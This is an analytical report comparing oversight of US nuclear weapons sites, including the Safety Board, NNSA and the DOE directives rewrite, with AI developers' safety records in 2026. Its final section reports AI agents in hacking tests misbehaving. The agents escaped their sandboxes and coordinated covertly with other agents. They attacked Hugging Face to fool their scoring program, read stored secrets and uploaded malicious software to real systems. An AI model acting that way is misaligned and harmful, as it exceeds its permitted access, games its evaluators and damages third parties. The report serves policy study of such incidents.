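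A secret state program under a deadline looks risky on either theory. Perrow and Sagan would expect the technology to cause accidents and officials to hide the close calls that could have served as warnings. Adding inspectors and procedures would help less than planners hoped, partly because people relax when they think somebody else is checking. At Y-12, for example, guards took the activists' hammering for maintenance work.

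La Porte's school is more hopeful about state programs, since the government ran the carriers and air traffic control. The good record of the Navy's nuclear propulsion program also supports that hope. But the organizations La Porte's group admired repeated well-understood tasks thousands of times, had money to spare for safety and answered to outsiders who would notice a failure. Frontier AI developers do something new each time they train a more capable model. A deadline would use up the spare time and money, and secrecy would shut out most of the people who could notice trouble. On this view, a government could still run such a project safely if its leaders were willing to fall behind schedule whenever the staff found something they did not understand.

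## Oversight reforms and whether they lasted

Since the 1970s, Congress has tried several times to stop the government from judging its own nuclear work. The argument that oversight of AI matters more than ownership depends on some of these reforms having worked, and having continued to work when they interfered with production.

### Breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission

By the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission had lost much of its credibility because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In long public hearings on emergency cooling for reactors in 1972 and 1973, some of its own experts described doubts that the commission had kept quiet. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began licensing civilian reactors the following January.

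In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. The NRC had no reactors of its own, so it lost nothing by closing one. By contrast, the acting head of NNSA wanted to stop work at PF-4 in 2013, but that meant stopping her own agency's program.

In the 1990s DOE came close to accepting an outside regulator for its sites. An advisory committee recommended one in 1995, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary agreed, and the NRC ran trial inspections at a few DOE facilities. Bill Richardson, a later energy secretary, dropped the plan for outside regulation in 1999, the same year the Rudman panel condemned the department's security.

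For commercial power reactors, the 1974 reform has lasted more than fifty years. But DOE can authorize some reactors itself, and President Trump ordered it to have at least three experimental ones running by July 4, 2026. *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel 2026) reported that DOE had overhauled its safety directives to speed this up, and had shown the new versions to the companies it was supposed to regulate but not to the public. DOE published the rules about a month later, and they cut environmental and security requirements, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the nuclear industry, said DOE had replaced hundreds of pages of detailed requirements with vague standards that would be hard to enforce (Lyman 2026, *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten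 Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*).

Shorter rules are not necessarily lax, since a small test reactor usually holds much less radioactive material than a power station. But for these reactors, a single department again promotes the technology, writes the safety rules and decides whether a company has followed them, an arrangement Congress abolished in 1974.

### How the Safety Board works

The weapons complex had no outside safety inspector until the end of the Cold War. In 1987 and 1988 DOE shut down the reactors that made its plutonium and tritium, at Hanford in Washington State and at Savannah River, amid doubts about their safety. In September 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) attributes the Board's creation to growing concern about how well DOE was protecting workers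 and the public. Congress let the Board investigate almost everything but left every decision to the Secretary of Energy, whom the law now describes as both "operator and regulator" of the sites.

The Board has five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to one party, according to DNFSB. They direct a staff of engineers, some of whom work full time at the largest sites, including Los Alamos, Pantex, Y-12 and Savannah River. These resident inspectors walk through the buildings, watch work, attend meetings and read the contractor's incident reports. Each week they send headquarters a page or two about what they found. The Board publishes these reports after a check for classified information, usually some weeks later, so contractors know that their mistakes may soon be public.

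The Board's strongest tool is a formal recommendation. The Board sends the Secretary a draft for comment and then publishes the final version. The Secretary normally has 45 days to publicly accept or reject it. If the Secretary rejects it, the Board can repeat it, and the Secretary must then explain the final decision to Congress. If the Secretary accepts it, DOE has to write a plan, normally within 90 days, and carry it out within a year or tell Congress why it needs longer. When the Board sees an imminent or severe threat, the recommendation also goes to the president. For smaller matters, the Board sends a letter called a reporting requirement, which obliges DOE to provide a report or briefing by a set date.

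The Board's 2009 recommendation on earthquake risk at PF-4 partly succeeded, as Los Alamos strengthened the building. But the Secretary can reject a recommendation. In 2019 the Board recommended better protection for people working near the tritium plants at Savannah River, where a fire after an earthquake could expose them to large doses. DOE refused, and the Board had to settle for requesting annual progress reports.

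The Board cannot give orders, so it depends heavily on information. The law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and documents it considers necessary. For most of the Board's history, DOE and its contractors cooperated fully.

### Safety rules with the force of law

Before the late 1980s, DOE's safety requirements were mostly internal orders that bound a contractor only through its contract. In 1988, when Congress renewed the law under which the government covers contractors' liability for nuclear accidents, it also let DOE fine them for breaking nuclear safety rules. DOE first had to write those rules. It issued Part 835, on protecting workers from radiation, in 1993, and Part 830, on running nuclear facilities safely, in stages from 1994 to 2001. Congress exempted several nonprofit operators, including the University of California, from paying the fines,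 and didn't end the exemption for new contracts until 2005.

Part 830 made the safety analysis a legal duty. A contractor must work within the analysis that DOE has approved, and it needs DOE's permission for any change that raises an "unreviewed safety question", such as a change that could make a known accident more likely or create a new kind of accident. At PF-4, this kind of review should catch jobs that have changed since someone last analyzed the fire risk, but three of the four recent glovebox fires followed changes that nobody had evaluated.

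DOE has argued that some of these rules waste effort. In the Federal Register (2018), it proposed dropping one test for an unreviewed safety question, which asked whether a change could reduce "a margin of safety". DOE said that people interpreted the phrase differently, that surveys of past decisions showed the test added no benefit beyond the others, and that the NRC had dropped a similar test from its own rules in 1999. DOE also wanted to stop approving the whole safety analysis every year, because it had already approved each important change. These complaints are specific and have some evidence behind them.

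In Recommendation 2020-1, the Board told DOE that DOE's requirements were not enough to ensure adequate protection, partly because some were ambiguous. DOE promised a new order on safety analyses by December 27, 2024, and experts from DOE, industry and the Board helped draft it. In May 2025 DOE wrote that it could no longer estimate when the order would be ready, as Lee (2026), the Board's only remaining member, told Congress.

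On May 29, 2026, DOE issued a rule under which 21 parts of its regulations would expire after a year unless the department acted to keep them. The list left out Parts 830 and 835 but included protections for contractor employees who report wrongdoing and the procedure for fining contractors over lapses in classified security. DOE used a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial changes, under which a rule takes effect unless someone objects. People objected, and DOE withdrew the rule on July 9, four days before it would have taken effect (Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026)). An identical proposal is still pending under the ordinary procedure, which requires DOE to answer the objections.

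Radiation protection is also in doubt. Part 835 sets dose limits and requires contractors to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even within those limits. In an internal memo of January 9, 2026, DOE announced that it would drop this principle. Campbell, Jochim and Noble (2026), in *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos*, explain that the dose limits would stay the same, and cite a report from later that month that the principle was still DOE's standard. The Board asked for the memo and any draft revision of Part 835, but had received neither by July.

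Officials can also leave a rule in place and exempt particular projects from it. By the spring of 2026, NNSA had approved permanent exemptions from Part 830's safety-analysis requirements for two projects at Pantex, the warhead plant. NNSA's specialists reviewed the requests, but the agency refused to show the Board their reviews because they were for internal use. The exemptions may be justified, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

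### NNSA and the panel that judged it a failure

Congress created NNSA after the Rudman panel's report on lost secrets, hoping that one agency with clear authority over the weapons work would be harder to ignore. The law, which took effect in March 2000, made NNSA a separate organization inside DOE. The Secretary could give it orders, but other DOE officials could not. President Clinton signed the law reluctantly and told Secretary Richardson to do the new administrator's job himself temporarily, with other DOE officials also holding NNSA posts. Members of Congress protested that this defeated the law's purpose, and NNSA got its own administrator, John Gordon, that summer.

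The reform did not end the lapses it was meant to prevent. NNSA was in charge during the missing-disk scandal of 2004, the discovery of classified papers in a mobile home in 2006 and the Y-12 break-in of 2012. A few months after the break-in, Congress set up a panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded US nuclear forces.

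The panel reported in late 2014 that the experiment with a semi-autonomous agency had failed. DOE and NNSA had overlapping headquarters staffs, so a laboratory could get instructions from several offices without getting a clear decision from any of them. Officials spent much of their time checking small transactions, and trust between the government and its contractors had broken down. The panel wanted to return NNSA to the Secretary's direct control and rename the department to make nuclear weapons more prominent in its mission, but Congress kept NNSA as it was.

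NNSA has lasted, but that is little evidence that it has succeeded. In the current dispute, the panel's report supports both people who complain about pointless paperwork and people who doubt that reorganization makes anyone safer.

Congress had also capped NNSA's federal staff but removed the cap in fiscal year 2023. In May 2024 the agency promised GAO that it would plan for the workforce it needed. Early in 2025 it halted the planning because of presidential directives, and its federal staff then shrank by about 12 percent. Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, reported that the losses had reduced the government's checks on the protection of nuclear material. In July 2025 the Board had asked DOE for twice-yearly briefings on how it would keep its safety oversight adequate and independent during such changes. A year later,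 DOE had not scheduled the first briefing.

### The 2018 order and the 2022 agreement

In 2017 the Board's chairman, Sean Sullivan, privately urged the White House to abolish it. In May 2018, DOE issued Order 140.1, which let the department decide what the Board was entitled to see and withhold drafts and other documents prepared before a decision was made.

At a public hearing that August, the Board's staff said that since the order they had struggled to get information about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and about safety problems at PF-4, according to Insurance Journal. Joyce Connery, a Board member, said that asking for an opinion after a decision "by definition leads to an uninformed decision." DOE officials called the changes benign and refused to suspend them. Tom Udall, then a New Mexico senator, answered that history had shown the department "cannot be blindly trusted to regulate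 itself."

Bruce Hamilton, who had replaced Sullivan as chairman, said there was evidence that the idea had circulated in DOE for more than a decade, under three presidents. If so, the pressure to limit the Board came from the department as much as from any one administration.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, Congress narrowed the Secretary's grounds for refusing access to the Board's staff and confirmed that the Board could see documents from before a decision, as long as it did not publish them. DOE replaced its order, and GAO later concluded that the old one had wrongly put DOE in charge of the Board's access. After more disputes, Congress told DOE and the Board to write down how they would work together. They signed an agreement in February 2022 and a more detailed supplement that June.

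The same act of Congress stopped most Board members from staying on after their terms ended while they waited for a successor, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. This later did the Board great harm, because a president could now empty it by not nominating anyone.

### One member left

In January 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board fell to two members and lost its quorum of three, GAO reported. It had lost its quorum only once before, within the previous two years. The acting chair, Thomas Summers, left when his term ended that October. The only remaining member was Patricia Lee, a radiation protection specialist who had spent two decades in senior posts at the Savannah River National Laboratory (American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*). Her term runs until October 2027. President Trump had nominated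 nobody by October 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) said in November 2026 that the White House had still not nominated enough members. A campaigners' appeal, reprinted in nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), blames the vacancies on recent administrations of both parties.

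As the Board's only member, Lee cannot issue formal recommendations or hold safety hearings. After a year without a quorum, the Board can offer DOE only nonbinding advice, The Spokesman-Review reported, citing GAO. But it kept some of its powers, Summers told ExchangeMonitor for its article *DNFSB authority reduced with only one member*. Lee and the staff can still inspect, investigate and write to the Secretary, because the Board had delegated some of its functions in advance. Some DOE officials then argued that they did not have to answer certain requests from a Board without a quorum. Lee replied that DOE's duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the Board has.

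Access deteriorated quickly. In her January 2026 report to Congress, Lee wrote that DOE had not formally refused any request but was slow to answer. In one case, NNSA's leaders were considering exempting an underground laboratory in Nevada from rules on automatic fire suppression and safe escape. NNSA compresses plutonium there in experiments that do not set off a full chain reaction. Its own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The Board's staff tried for five months to discuss the fire risks, and in the meantime NNSA conditionally approved the exemption.

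On March 10, 2026, two senior officials, James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of DOE's cleanup office, sent a memo to every field office. They wrote that the Board was an advisory body and told staff to refer doubtful requests to headquarters instead of answering them. Staff were not to give the Board drafts of new standards or internal deliberations. The memo said the Secretary could withhold information outside the Board's legal remit, such as information about the safety of the weapons themselves. Where DOE's existing orders conflicted with the memo, the memo would take precedence until the orders were rewritten.

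The Board answered these points from the text of the law in an April 29 letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright (DNFSB 2026). The Secretary must provide the access that "the Board considers necessary", and may refuse only a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the information for their job. Congress settled the question of drafts in the 2020 act. The law does exclude the safety of atomic weapons from the Board's functions, but its next sentence, which McConnell and Sosson left out, entitles the Board to any weapons information it needs for its other work. The Board conceded that it does not oversee weapon design, but claimed oversight of the plants that assemble and dismantle weapons.

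DOE is right that the Board's staff cannot direct operations and that many buildings on DOE sites are outside the Board's remit. The Board has a much stronger case on access, because Congress had already rejected the same argument after 2018. But when DOE refuses access, the Board's main remedy is to complain to DOE and to Congress.

The next complaint went to Congress on July 10. DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit denials in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history. The denials were these:

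- NNSA's regular call with its sites about safety and operations, which the Board's staff used to join.
- Full versions of two managers' reports on the Nevada test site. NNSA first stopped sending them, then sent them with passages blacked out.
- The full schedule of safety analyses for the Nevada site.
- A weekly summary of events at Y-12.
- Meetings at which NNSA decides which buildings and safety systems to repair first. The staff had attended for ten years.
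- The specialists' reviews behind the Pantex exemptions.
- Meetings of the council that plans the underground plutonium experiments.
- The council's schedule for those experiments.

The eight denials mostly cut off plans, schedules and conversations, which the staff use to spot a problem before anyone has spent money on it. None kept an inspector out of a plutonium building. The inspectors at Los Alamos still wrote up the June furnace fire within days, and the Board warned Congress about it (Horwath 2026, *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire*). The campaigners overstate the loss when they say in their appeal that the public is no longer informed of potential safety problems. In October the trade press could still report, from a September document by the Board's staff, that the WIPP repository had narrowly avoided two accidents in August (ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced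 two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026)). The Nevada site has probably lost the most outside scrutiny, since five of the eight denials concerned it or the experiments there. Its case drew attention in the state in November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren 2026) reported on the blacked-out reports and missing schedules.

The Board counted a longer list of requests as refused because DOE had left them unanswered for so long. One was for the annual report on preventing accidental chain reactions, which was due on January 31. The Board had required it since 2022 because DOE often struggles to keep enough specialists in that field, as Los Alamos did after 2011. Without the report, outsiders have no current figures showing whether the problem has returned. Another request concerned the electrical testers that technicians use on nuclear explosives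 at Pantex. A faulty tester could send stray current into an explosive. NNSA cooperated with a review of the testers until March 11, the day after the date on the memo, and then paused it to consider whether the Board had the right to ask.

Several of the missing documents concern the effort to make more plutonium pits. In August 2025, NNSA's acting head set up a team to speed production and told it to look at reducing safety-analysis requirements and reconsidering criticality controls. The Board asked for the team's draft plan and a separate DOE study of the pit program, but received neither. It noted that its access was shrinking while production was growing and DOE was rewriting its safety standards.

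### The directives overhaul

DOE runs its sites mainly through internal directives, which total hundreds of pages and cover subjects from construction to accident reporting. Unlike a regulation, a new directive does not need a public comment period, and DOE applies it to a contractor by amending the contract. In 2025 DOE began Project Velocity, a broad review of its directives, and on August 13, 2026 it released the first batch of changes.

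Sources disagree on the number of directives, partly because they count different things. In May 2026 Mark Davis, the deputy director for operations at Los Alamos, spoke of roughly 80 orders, but those were orders under review (ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026)). Berkeley Lab, a DOE science center in California, says the first phase revised or canceled "approximately 58", of which 34 applied to its own contract. Two senior Democrats in Congress count 46 revisions and four cancellations, for a total of 50. DOE's announcement gave no total, and the difference between 58 and 50 has no public explanation. The difference may come from changes that DOE planned for the first phase but did not release that day, or from different ways of counting a directive with several parts.

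The laboratories' directors had asked for such a review. At a conference in January, Thom Mason of Los Alamos and Kimberly Budil of Livermore argued that rules are usually added after an incident and are then very hard to remove, even when they become a burden. They wanted DOE to review all the rules and rely more on commercial standards where the hazard is low. This account comes from an opponent, the Livermore-area watchdog group Tri-Valley CAREs. DOE argued that outdated and duplicate requirements take up scientists' time, and that Congress, GAO and the National Academies had been saying so for more than thirty years (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026)). It said it was keeping strong protections for workers and the public.

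The directors have a point about accumulating rules. Hamre's commission found DOE's security spending aimless in 2002, and the Augustine-Mies panel complained in 2014 of officials who checked transactions instead of results. Duplicate forms also leave criticality engineers less time for glovebox work. But neither the directors nor DOE has published an estimate of how many hours the old directives took, or a list of those that added nothing to safety, so their case for this set of changes is much less specific than DOE's 2018 proposal on Part 830.

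Tri-Valley CAREs answers that serious accidents often prompted the rules, and that the rules have made the sites safer. The steep fall in criticality accidents after the 1960s fits that view, although it does not show that every later rule is still worth keeping.

On November 20 Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund DOE, asked its inspector general to investigate. They wrote that the changes weaken critical safety protections and remove the standard system for reporting incidents and injuries (Senate Appropriations Committee (2026)). They asked what safety analysis DOE had done beforehand and whether contractors had drafted any of the new language. DOE had already said it worked with laboratory leaders, so the regulated organizations had a say in their own rules.

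Losing standard incident reports could do lasting damage even if nothing else changed. The official account of the 2011 photograph exists because DOE's rules required Los Alamos to file an occurrence report. If each site could choose what to report and how, investigators would find it much harder to compare sites or notice repeated mistakes.

The Board had asked in March for a briefing on all the planned changes to safety standards, and urged DOE to keep using the system in which the department's own experts and the Board comment on drafts. In April the Board wrote that DOE had stopped using it. In June, New Mexico's top environmental official told the state legislature's committee on radioactive materials that the Trump administration could curtail the state's power to oversee federal sites, especially Los Alamos (Raw Story's *Whistleblower sounds alarm as Trump moves to silence nuclear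 watchdogs* (2026)).

### What protected the reforms that lasted

The reforms differ in what it takes to undo or avoid them.

| Reform | What it rests on | How officials have got around it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC licensing, 1974 | A law, and a license that commercial reactors need | DOE authorizes some experimental reactors itself | In force for commercial reactors |
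| Safety Board, 1988 | A law giving it the right to information | Empty seats, refused requests | One member out of five |
| Parts 830 and 835, 1993 to 2001 | Regulations, which need public comment to change | Permanent exemptions for particular facilities | In force, with changes under discussion |
| NNSA, 2000 | A law | Fewer federal staff | Intact, but short of people who check |
| Access agreement, 2022 | The two agencies' signatures | A memo to field offices | Broken, according to the Board |
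| DOE's directives | The department's own decision | DOE rewrites them | About 50 changed at once |

Laws have kept all of these bodies in existence but have not kept them effective. The Board's legal right to information is as strong in 2026 as it was in 2022, but it receives much less. Regulations have lasted better than directives because DOE had to publish its plans to change them and answer objections, which gave outsiders time to notice. When DOE tried to skip that step in May, objections stopped it, at least for a while.

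It also matters who is harmed when an oversight body stops working. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate gas pipelines, lost its quorum in February 2017. Pipeline companies could not get their projects approved, so they pressed for new members, and the Senate confirmed two that August. When the Safety Board lost its quorum, no warhead or pit needed its approval, so work continued under less oversight and DOE had no reason to want the seats filled.

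State regulators have this kind of power over DOE. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not fine the department for past violations of hazardous-waste law, but Congress reversed the ruling within six months. DOE cannot legally run WIPP without New Mexico's permit, so the state's move to revoke it on December 4, reported by the Associated Press, is a threat the Board could never make. But the state's power covers only hazardous waste, and a regulator that answers to local voters may care more about waste drums near their homes than about national priorities.

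Nobody has yet traced an accident to the changes of 2025 and 2026, which are too recent for accident rates to show much about their effects. The United States has not had a process criticality accident since 1978, but much of the equipment and training behind that record dates from years of closer oversight, so any harm from the changes could take a long time to appear.

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board for a government AI project would be harder to ignore than the Safety Board, because it would have to approve training runs before they started. If the president left its seats empty, the project would stop, so people who wanted the project to move quickly would have a reason to fill them. They might also look for an exemption, as NNSA did at Pantex, or move the work to an agency outside the board's reach, as the administration did with experimental reactors. A law creating such a board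 would have to specify who can grant an exemption and require them to publish their reasons.

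## How the AI companies' own record compares

The AI companies judge most of their own safety work, much as DOE does, and no outside board approves their training runs. Until 2026 there were few accidents to judge them by. Between July and September of that year, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all admitted that their models had broken into real organizations' computers during tests. Because of the investigations that followed, it is now possible to ask about the companies what people have long asked about the laboratories: what went wrong, who noticed, how soon the public heard, who could inspect, and what consequences those responsible faced.

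The accident rates of the laboratories and the AI companies can't be compared. The laboratories' record covers eighty years and includes deaths, while the known AI incidents are all recent and affected computer systems and private data.

### Guarding the model weights

The usual scale for security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study led by Sella Nevo. The study defines five levels by the strongest attacker a company could probably stop. The sizes in the table are rough illustrations.

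| Level | Attacker the company should be able to stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
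| 5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Level 5 attackers may have expertise years ahead of anything publicly known, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements. Klaus Fuchs was a level 5 threat, an insider working for a state that badly wanted the bomb. Wartime Los Alamos did not stop him, so the government has failed to provide the protection Aschenbrenner wants for model weights.

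Outsiders don't know which level any company meets. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gave a personal estimate because no company had stated its level publicly. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had adopted protections meant to stop most attackers, excluding states that target it specifically and the most sophisticated insiders. That is roughly level 3. Meta describes its weight security in its July 2026 evaluation report on the model Muse Spark 1.1. Readers have only the companies' word for how well these measures work. An essay for the think tank IFP by some of the RAND study's authors has since proposed a national "sprint" to reach level 5, which suggests that they think the industry is still well short of it.

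The known thefts involve people and documents more than model weights. In early 2023 a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, and the breach became public when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential files about the computers on which Google trains its models. Like Fuchs, Ding had permission to see the files he took. In May 2026 an attack on widely used open-source software reached what OpenAI called a "limited subset" of its source code, according to the security firm Tech Jacks Solutions.

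In February 2026, Google said that state-backed hackers had not breached frontier models, but that it had seen more attempts to copy models by sending them many questions and learning from the answers (Paganini 2026). The weapons laboratories have no equivalent problem, because they have no customers. The lack of a known theft of frontier weights is only mildly reassuring, because it took eight years to identify Fuchs and frontier models have been a valuable target for less time than that.

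Guarding model weights also does not protect the companies' know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal it and proposes a matching five-level scale. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of this know-how.

### Four companies, one kind of accident

The 2026 break-ins happened during the companies' pre-release tests of how well their models could hack. These tests normally run without the safeguards built into customers' versions, so the test environment has to contain the model.

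| Company | When its models entered outside systems | Who found out | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | OpenAI's security staff, after the victim had announced a break-in | July 21 |
| Anthropic | January 2026 (one incident), April or later (three) | Anthropic, searching its records after OpenAI's disclosure | July 30 (three), September (one) |
| Meta | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | August 5 |
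| Google | May 2026 | An outside testing firm, which told the companies in late July | September 18, after a newspaper report |

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI gave each agent, a copy of a model working on its own, a hacking exercise inside a sealed-off virtual computer. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

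The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related problem in July did not know about the messages. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the on-call staff let the test continue. On July 5, after agents had overloaded a shared service, the security team opened an investigation. The team made repairs, and the tests resumed three days before the attack on Hugging Face began in earnest. The on-call decision resembles one at PF-4 in 2011, when a supervisor let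 casting continue in a room where someone had just put too much plutonium together.

OpenAI already had automatic monitors that would probably have worked, but it had not extended them to these tests. The monitors read its models' written reasoning during much of its training and coding. They would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had also set exercises that may have had no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of its models, and 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed with each other came from that group. Some earlier training had also rewarded models for cheating.

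Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Willison (2026) writes that OpenAI realized it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been canceled. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. OpenAI (2026) said then that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee a review with outside advisers.

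Wijk and Cotra, of the nonprofit evaluator METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. The company let them read more than a thousand unedited records of agents' work and twice invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. But OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the break-in to its own systems and its plans to fix the problems. It could also remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their only payment was about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They also admitted that some of their drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

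Their candor makes the report more credible, but it also shows how much such an investigation depends on the company's goodwill. Although the Safety Board's inspectors have lost access to some documents and meetings, the contractor they inspect does not choose their questions or edit their findings.

OpenAI lost time and money because of the incident. It paused part of its training, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold at the end of August. It also delayed the release of its Astra model. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Los Alamos staff broke a similar rule in 2011, which told them to stop and leave the material alone, so OpenAI will need to practice its rule as well as publish it.

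#### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 records of its own tests. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had found three incidents by July 24. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. In one, a model reached a real company's database with several hundred rows. In another, a model put malicious software in a public repository for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The first two organizations Anthropic reached had not noticed the incidents.

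The outside firm Irregular had built the tests. Irregular and Anthropic had misunderstood each other about internet access, so the models had a connection that Anthropic had told them did not exist. Neither organization had verified that the environment was sealed, and nobody was watching closely enough to catch the mistake as it happened. Anthropic later conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, a weakness that the double contingency rule in plutonium work exists to prevent.

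At first Anthropic thought the models had mostly made an honest mistake, because they kept describing the real internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now thought the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded the malicious software, worried the company most. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehavior this serious.

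Anthropic had also missed an incident from January, which it found in August while collecting records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. METR's investigation at Anthropic has wider terms than the one at OpenAI. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators, who can look beyond the period of the incidents.

Anthropic deserves credit for correcting its own account within six weeks. Los Alamos took much longer to face the faults in its criticality program, even though inspectors were pointing them out. But Anthropic looked for these incidents only after another company had a worse one, and its first search was incomplete. The public would have learned much less if the company had stopped after that search.

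Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In the spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and frozen changes to its training exercises for about a month, because staff were producing new exercises faster than they could check them. More than 10 percent of the exercises had problems. In some cases automatic monitors had flagged a faulty exercise, but reviewers had dismissed the warning as a false alarm, as guards at Y-12 habitually did in 2012.

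#### Meta, Google and a government tester

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much as other companies' models had, and promised a full account after an investigation. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the incident to a configuration error.

Google took longer to tell the public. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test run by Irregular, which says it told the affected developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents about seven weeks later, on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google said it had contacted the affected companies, and that the model stopped when it recognized that the systems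 were real. Sabin's source said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards for such tests. The delay was short compared with Rocky Flats, but it might have been longer without the newspaper's report.

The same contractor was involved in the Anthropic and Google cases, and its spokesperson said the Google incident had the same security issues as those at other companies. A shared supplier can expose several companies to the same mistake. DOE sites share incident reports, so one site can learn from another. The AI developers learned of this fault only after one of them searched its records.

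The British government had a similar accident. On August 4 its AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models before and after release, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Staff had deliberately given the model internet access. They had no customers to win and their whole job was safety, which suggests that the main difficulty is in testing such models, whoever does it.

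The known incidents are probably a small part of the total. METR documented dozens more cases of misbehaving agents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log every such incident and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. DOE has had a similar system for decades. Without one, a company's record may look good because the company has done little to find incidents.

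### Safety culture inside the companies

OpenAI announced on October 9 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

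The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company's objection was to the manner of communicating with METR, the evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, all three said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

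Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about confidential information while warning of a real danger. The evidence from OpenAI's investigation is not public, so outsiders can't judge whether the punishment was fair. The effect on the remaining staff may matter more, because researchers who saw colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator have reason to hesitate before contacting one themselves.

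The laboratories have done no better on this point. Sandia fired Shawn Carpenter for taking evidence of Chinese hacking to the Army and the FBI, and a jury later ruled in his favor. DOE does have rules that protect contractor employees who report wrongdoing, but in May it proposed letting them expire.

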